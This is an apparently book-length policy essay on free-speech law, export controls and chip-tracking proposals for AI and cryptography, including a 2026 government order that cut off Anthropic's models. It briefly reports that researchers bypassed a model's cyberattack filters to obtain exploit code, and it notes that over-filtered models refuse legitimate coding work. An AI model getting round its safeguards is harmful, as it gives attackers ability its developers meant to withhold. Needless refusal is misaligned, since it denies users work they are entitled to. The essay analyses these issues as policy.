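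Security clearances could give the government a way around these limits. People who receive one normally sign a secrecy agreement, and courts enforce such agreements. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer hand over his earnings from a book he had published without the required review, even though the government did not claim that the book contained secrets. A cryptographer who accepted a clearance might therefore give up rights that the government could not take by an ordinary rule.

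### Attack software

The nearest precedent for a program that carries out an attack is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which a hacker magazine had posted a program that removed the encryption from DVDs. The federal appeals court in New York agreed that the code was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did. Congress had passed a law against such tools, and a similar law against programs that forge bank signatures would probably survive a free-speech challenge.

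AI makes the distinction between a paper and a program less useful. In the 1990s, turning a mathematical description into working software took skill and time. A coding model can now do much of that work from a clearly written paper. If the government banned only the program, an attacker could have a model recreate it from the paper, so officials would struggle to show that the ban reduced the harm. They would be tempted to ban the paper too, which has the strongest free-speech protection.

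### An AI model's answers

The first American court to consider whether a chatbot's answers are speech, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), did not decide the question. A mother had sued a chatbot company over her son's death, and the company argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbot's words. The judge was "not prepared" to hold that they were speech at such an early stage, and the case later settled (Lyons, *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, 2026).

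Lyons argues that many chatbot answers are protected speech. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) agrees and says people can acknowledge the tragedy without abandoning free-speech principles. Probably the best reason for this view came in 2023 from the law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley and the computer scientist Peter Henderson, who argued that users have a right to receive information and to use tools to create their own speech, whether or not a machine has any rights.

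On that reasoning, a student who asks a model why HAWK failed has a strong claim to the answer, but someone who tells a model to break into a bank does not, because the model would be carrying out an attack and not just describing one. A government order to refuse all questions about weaknesses in cryptography would block both, so it would be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. The restrictions OpenAI and Anthropic announced for customers raise no such problem if the companies adopted them freely, because the First Amendment limits the government, not private businesses.

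### Are model weights speech?

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make an AI model work. No American court is known to have ruled on whether publishing them is speech. In March 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a federal judge refused to block a California law requiring AI companies to disclose information about their training data. That case, which is on appeal, is about forcing a company to speak rather than restricting what it publishes.

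The law professor Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that model weights are tools rather than speech. A programmer can learn how a program works by reading its source code. But even an expert can't understand a model by reading its billions of numbers, and has to run it or analyse it with other software. Rozenshtein therefore compares weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, which the Ninth Circuit left out of its *Bernstein* ruling.

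The main counterargument is that people publish weights so that others can study and build on them. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, led a comment to the Commerce Department warning that export controls on publishing weights could hinder scientific discussion. Prominent computer scientists and law professors signed it. The Abundance Institute, which favours new technology, argued in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024) that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models.

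The government could not ban a song or a video game because it disliked the contents, even though nobody can read the file, so illegibility alone cannot settle whether model weights are protected speech. Rozenshtein accepts the video game example and allows that a ban on weights might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all. He replies that most people use models through a company's servers and never need the weights. This is true of ordinary users, but a researcher who wants to examine how a model breaks ciphers, or a company that cannot send its data to somebody else's servers, may have no substitute for the weights.

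Rozenshtein is probably right that courts would give model weights less protection than a paper or source code. A rule that restricted only models with a proven ability to break widely used encryption would have a reasonable chance of surviving intermediate scrutiny, because it would target what the model can do. The government would still have to show that the rule helped, which would be hard if anyone could download an equally capable foreign model.

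### Why a request is hard to challenge

All of these protections apply only when the government has ordered something, but the pause in AI cryptography research apparently began with a request. VandeHei likens the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

The Supreme Court restricts informal government pressure on speech. In the 1950s a Rhode Island commission wrote to book distributors, listing titles it thought unsuitable for the young and reminding them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer then visited one distributor to ask what it had done about the listed books. The commission had no power to ban a book, but in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) the court held that it was running an unlawful system of censorship.

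In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed that officials may persuade but not coerce. The National Rifle Association said that New York's financial regulator had offered an insurer leniency over unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with the group. The justices let the lawsuit go ahead, but in 2025 a lower court ruled that the regulator did not have to pay damages, because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

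An AI company could argue that a request from the NSA is coercive when the government can delay the company's models. But it would need evidence of a threat, and it would probably lose officials' goodwill by suing. The argument would be especially hard for OpenAI to make because its chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly said the government is right to make these decisions.

Outsiders would find it even harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users sued, saying federal officials had pressed companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court rejected the suit because the plaintiffs could not show that government pressure, rather than the companies' own policies, had caused the removals or was likely to cause more. A university cryptographer who wanted to read an unpublished AI result would have the same problem, since Anthropic and OpenAI describe limiting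 access as their own responsible practice. The companies' researchers have little recourse either, because a private employer can tell its staff to stop a project for almost any reason.

In 1979, officials also began with a request, but *The Progressive* refused and they had to sue. Within three weeks, a judge had heard both sides and published reasons that anyone could criticise. The AI companies have mostly cooperated, and as far as the public knows, the NSA has not had to justify the pause to any court.

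## Export controls and built-in controls for AI models and chips

The NSA's reported pause on AI cryptography research began with a request. In June 2026, the Commerce Department went further and issued Anthropic a legal order under export controls, which had once limited the length of encryption keys. Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models as a result. Some members of Congress also want the chips that run such models to report their location.

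### A rule on model weights

Until 2025, export controls on AI applied almost entirely to chips. In January of that year, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration added model weights to the control list. Its AI Diffusion Rule covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless the developer had published the weights for anyone to download. A developer with 25,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach that number in about 46 days. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights to most of the world, although firms based in the United States and 18 allied countries were largely exempt.

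Like the 40-bit limit on encryption keys, the limit of 10^26 training operations was easy to check but would not have stayed meaningful for long. Faster computers made 40-bit keys useless. Better training methods similarly weaken a limit on training, because they let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations.

The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before most of its provisions were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". The administration promised a replacement, but the law firm Jenner & Block wrote in *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* that its form was still unknown. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said on ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter, that the administration was not enforcing the Biden-era controls on models when it introduced its own model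 controls.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for general use and had filters to stop it from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic released Mythos, which had fewer filters, only to selected organisations that defend software.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to have a licence to give either model to any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

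Officials had learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had bypassed Fable's filters. The researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the account of the government's side given by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and when Anthropic refused, officials used export controls as a last resort against what he compared to a working cyber weapon.

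Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. When it tested other models, several identified the same flaws, and all of them could write the same demonstration. The models tested included Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which publishes its models' weights. If Anthropic's tests were right, an attacker could still download Kimi and produce the demonstration despite the order. The think tank R Street quoted an outside security researcher who had reviewed the findings and said Amazon's researchers had asked only what "normal defenders would ask AI".

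Officials still had some reason to worry, because a trick that works on a harmless task may lead to one that works on a dangerous task. Anthropic predicted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that somebody would eventually find a way to bypass the filters across a wide range of attacks. But the same was true of its competitors' models, which the government reportedly had no plans to restrict.

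On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company had also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing and computing power for joint research. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be harder while the government might switch off its products.

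The shutdown also affected people who defend computer systems. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argued that the order hurt these defenders, angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors.

### Is an answer an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get a licence for a particular kind of export. The department can send one without first publishing a draft or taking comments. It often sends these letters to chip companies, but Just Security, a law and policy site, called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

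The order relied partly on the idea of a deemed export, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's country. The NSA employee who warned cryptographers in 1977 had used much the same reasoning about foreigners in a lecture audience. Whether it fits an AI model depends on what officials are trying to control:

- **Weights** fit best, because they are the technology itself. But they normally stay on the company's servers, so a control on weights would mainly affect foreign employees who work with them.
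- **Particular answers** might count as technology if they contained information needed to build something already on the control list, such as tools for cyberattacks.
- **Access to the running model** is the hardest to fit, because the user sends a question and gets an answer without ever receiving the model.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, doubts that the order could lawfully cover access by foreigners in the United States. Export rules have treated cloud computing as a service, and in 2016 the Commerce Department wrote that potential access to a technology does not release it. Commerce could answer that access allows distillation, in which a rival copies a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. That risk is real, but people can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough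 effort, and the rules do not treat showing object code to a foreigner as a deemed export. Rozenshtein adds that the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question. Similarly, the relaxed rules of 2000 ended Daniel Bernstein's case before the full appeals court could hear it.

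### Voluntary review before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that expressly ruled out mandatory licensing of AI models. It set up a voluntary review instead. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the process is meant to work as follows:

1. Agencies including the NSA use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the framework covers.
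2. The developer gives the government 30 days to examine a covered model.
3. The developer then releases it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The president had dropped a planned 90-day review after industry leaders objected that it would slow American companies down, according to R Street. Officials finished the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the framework leaves out American open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The exemption helps American developers compete with cheap Chinese models, but early review matters most for open-weight models, because a developer cannot take back published weights the way Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours.

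OpenAI's next release suggests how voluntary the process is. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had planned to open the model to everyone. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a wider launch. Later that month, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that two people had told CNBC the government was now deciding which organisations got early access to new models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve companies' releases.

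Conner (2026) calls this a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal site Lawfare. He had argued this at more length in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the left-leaning Center for American Progress. No single step amounted to licensing, he wrote, but the government now sets the standards, decides who gets early access and influences the release date, and every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion.

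Conner is right about the few companies whose models are powerful enough to be covered. They can refuse, but when Anthropic refused a request, it received an order. In some ways these companies have less protection than encryption exporters had in the 1990s. For products on the Commerce Control List, officials had to decide by a fixed deadline and state the basis for any refusal. AI companies face secret tests, and the public cannot see which models the framework covers or whether the companies may share them with foreign governments. Delaying an AI release also keeps the model from Americans, whereas the 1990s rules did not restrict sales to them.

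The government has an argument for acting this way, since Congress had passed no law for models like these and publishing the tests would show attackers which abilities worry officials most. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law with a fair and transparent process. Conner and Anthropic disagree with the administration mainly over who decides, by what standard, and whether a court can review the decision.

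Early access shares a risk with key escrow. The Congressional Research Service warns that government systems will be a target for hackers because they will hold sensitive details about many companies' models.

### How models differ from encryption software

Critics often compare controls on AI models with the failed controls on encryption. The comparison holds better for published weights than for models that stay on a company's servers.

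| | Encryption software in the 1990s | Leading AI models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to create | One skilled programmer's time | Hundreds of millions of dollars or more |
| Copying | A floppy disk was enough | Easy once published, but running a copy takes expensive chips |
| Foreign substitutes | Hundreds of products of uneven quality | A few strong Chinese models, some months behind |
| Use without a copy | Defeats much of the purpose | Normal |
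| Who suffers from a weaker product | The user, whose data thieves can read | Users whose legitimate work it refuses to do |

Training a leading AI model costs far more than writing encryption software. Phil Zimmermann wrote the first version of PGP largely on his own, while Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, and companies have spent far more since. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, so the government has a handful of companies to watch instead of thousands of programmers. But a finished model can be cheap to imitate, for example through distillation, which trains another model on its outputs.

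A model with a trillion one-byte weights fills a terabyte, which anyone can copy in a little over two hours over a gigabit-per-second connection. Running it at full size takes a rack of expensive chips, whereas PGP ran on any home computer. Export controls on chips can therefore partly limit the use of published models, although people can rent chips and shrink models to run on cheaper machines.

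American companies already use Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that its customer service relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap. American export controls cannot stop foreign buyers from using Chinese models such as Qwen or Kimi, but they can keep the best models from those buyers until Chinese developers catch up. The same argument for delay supported the 40-bit limit on encryption exports, although the delay may last months for AI models rather than the years it lasted for encryption.

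Good encryption has to run on the customer's own machine, because sending a secret to a server for encryption reveals it to the server. An AI company, by contrast, can sell answers without handing over its model. It can also filter requests, close a suspect's account and fix a mistake for every user at once, which nobody could do with a copy of PGP in Moscow.

Shoppers with 40-bit browsers were easier to rob, and their weak encryption made other people safer only through what intelligence agencies might learn from it. An AI model that refuses to look for bugs also leaves programmers and their customers worse off, but the refusal may protect other people, because a model that finds flaws for a defender can find them for a thief. Encryption helps criminals mostly by letting them hide, while a powerful model can help them attack. The case for limiting models is therefore stronger in principle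 than the case for limiting encryption was, provided the limits stop attackers from getting the ability elsewhere.

Model weights, like PGP's code, are hard to contain once published. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, so export rules can work only at the right chokepoints. A licence can restrict a private transfer of unpublished weights, and good security can make theft harder, but neither can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

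The old objection that controls come too late is much weaker for hosted models, since the company can enforce a limit every day. But controls can still affect customers at home, as they did with encryption. Export rules left most Americans with the 40-bit version of Netscape's browser, and the order to Anthropic cut off every American. R Street points out that a company would struggle to separate American users from foreign ones, since anyone can disguise their location with a VPN and an American can forward an answer abroad. Stricter identity checks would help, but they would require everyone to show a passport to use a chatbot.

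### Checking where a chip is

Smugglers get AI chips to China even though chips, as physical goods, look easier to control than software. Typically, a company in a third country buys the chips and ships them on. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024. The range is wide because officials rarely learn where a chip goes after its first delivery.

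The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require ways to verify the location of advanced chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, lists three: inspections of data centres, statements by companies and signals from the chips. A dishonest buyer can sign a false statement, and inspectors cannot visit every data centre often, so signals are the strictest option. Suppose an American company sells chips to a data centre near Singapore. One way to check them would be this:

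1. A server in Singapore sends a chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it, which proves that this particular chip is answering.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. A reply after 3 milliseconds therefore means that the chip is within about 300 kilometres.
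5. If the chip repeatedly fails to answer in time, the seller tells the Commerce Department.

A chip in Guangzhou, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre. A smuggler cannot speed up the reply, so the practical way to cheat is to extract the chip's private key and put it in a device near Singapore. Even a chip that is where it should be may fail the test when the network is busy, so the server would have to test several times and use the fastest reply.

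Supporters argue that this would show officials which shipments had gone missing while there was still time to investigate the buyer. It might also let the government approve more exports, because officials could rely less on buyers' promises.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the opposite. They put nothing in writing, and Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Foster has an interest in the claim, but it is believable because Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional software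 that could estimate a chip's location from the delay in its replies.

Congress may soon decide on new chip controls through the annual defence bill, which it has passed every year for more than half a century. In November, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported that three chip measures, including the Chip Security Act, might be added to the bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip bills. The main one would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act is probably one of the other two. Neither chamber had passed the final defence bill by 5 December.

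### Switching a chip off

A location check can reveal that a chip is missing, but the smuggler can keep using it. Some researchers and officials have therefore proposed chips that the seller or a government could disable. A simple "stop" command would not be enough, because a smuggler could disconnect the chip from the internet so that it never received the command. A better design makes the chip depend on permission that runs out:

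1. The manufacturer builds a public key into every chip.
2. An authority uses the matching private key to sign a licence for one chip, valid for, say, 90 days.
3. The chip checks the signature and works until the licence expires.
4. If the owner cannot get a new licence, the chip slows down or stops.

In August 2025 Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, rejected built-in controls for chips in a post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He compared them to the Clipper chip, which he said had created a central weakness that an enemy could exploit. He argued that tracking a lost phone was different because the owner chooses to turn that feature on.

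Nvidia had a commercial reason to make this argument. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to ask whether the chips it sold in China contained backdoors. Customers in any country might hesitate to build a data centre that the US government could switch off. The argument is still right about remote disabling, though it is mostly wrong about location checks.

The location check above uses a random number, a signature and a clock. It reveals to the server which chip answered and roughly where it is, but nothing about the customer's data or the model running on the chip. Unlike Clipper, the check decrypts nothing. However, a company or an army may want to hide where its data centre is, and any new code that answers network messages may contain a flaw. Engineers can limit the danger from flaws by keeping the code small and separate from the customer's work.

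Remote disabling has the weakness Reber described, because thousands of customers would depend on the same authority. If its servers failed for more than 90 days, or an attacker blocked renewals for that long, honest data centres would shut down along with the smugglers'. An attacker who stole the private key could issue licences for smuggled chips, and one who secretly replaced the public key in a new batch of chips, as intruders replaced a constant in Juniper's firewalls, could decide which of those chips worked. Year-long licences would give the authority more time to repair a failure, but would also give smugglers a year's use of each chip.

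Even this design avoids some of Clipper's problems. A thief with a stolen escrow key can secretly read old calls, and nobody can make those calls private again. If a chip is disabled, its owner notices at once, and the authority could in principle restore it. Criminals could get around Clipper by using encryption software, but anyone who wants to use a smuggled chip has to defeat the lock on that chip. Buyers of the fastest AI chips also have few alternatives, whereas Clipper's buyers had many.

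Foreign customers may find more alternatives to American suppliers if the United States gives them a reason to look. They refused to buy phones whose encryption keys were held by the U.S. government, and R Street argues that the Fable shutdown has already encouraged other countries to develop their own AI. A remote switch requires much more trust from these customers than a location check, which reveals only what they usually have to tell the seller anyway. With a switch, they would have to trust every future American government with the computers in their hospitals and banks.
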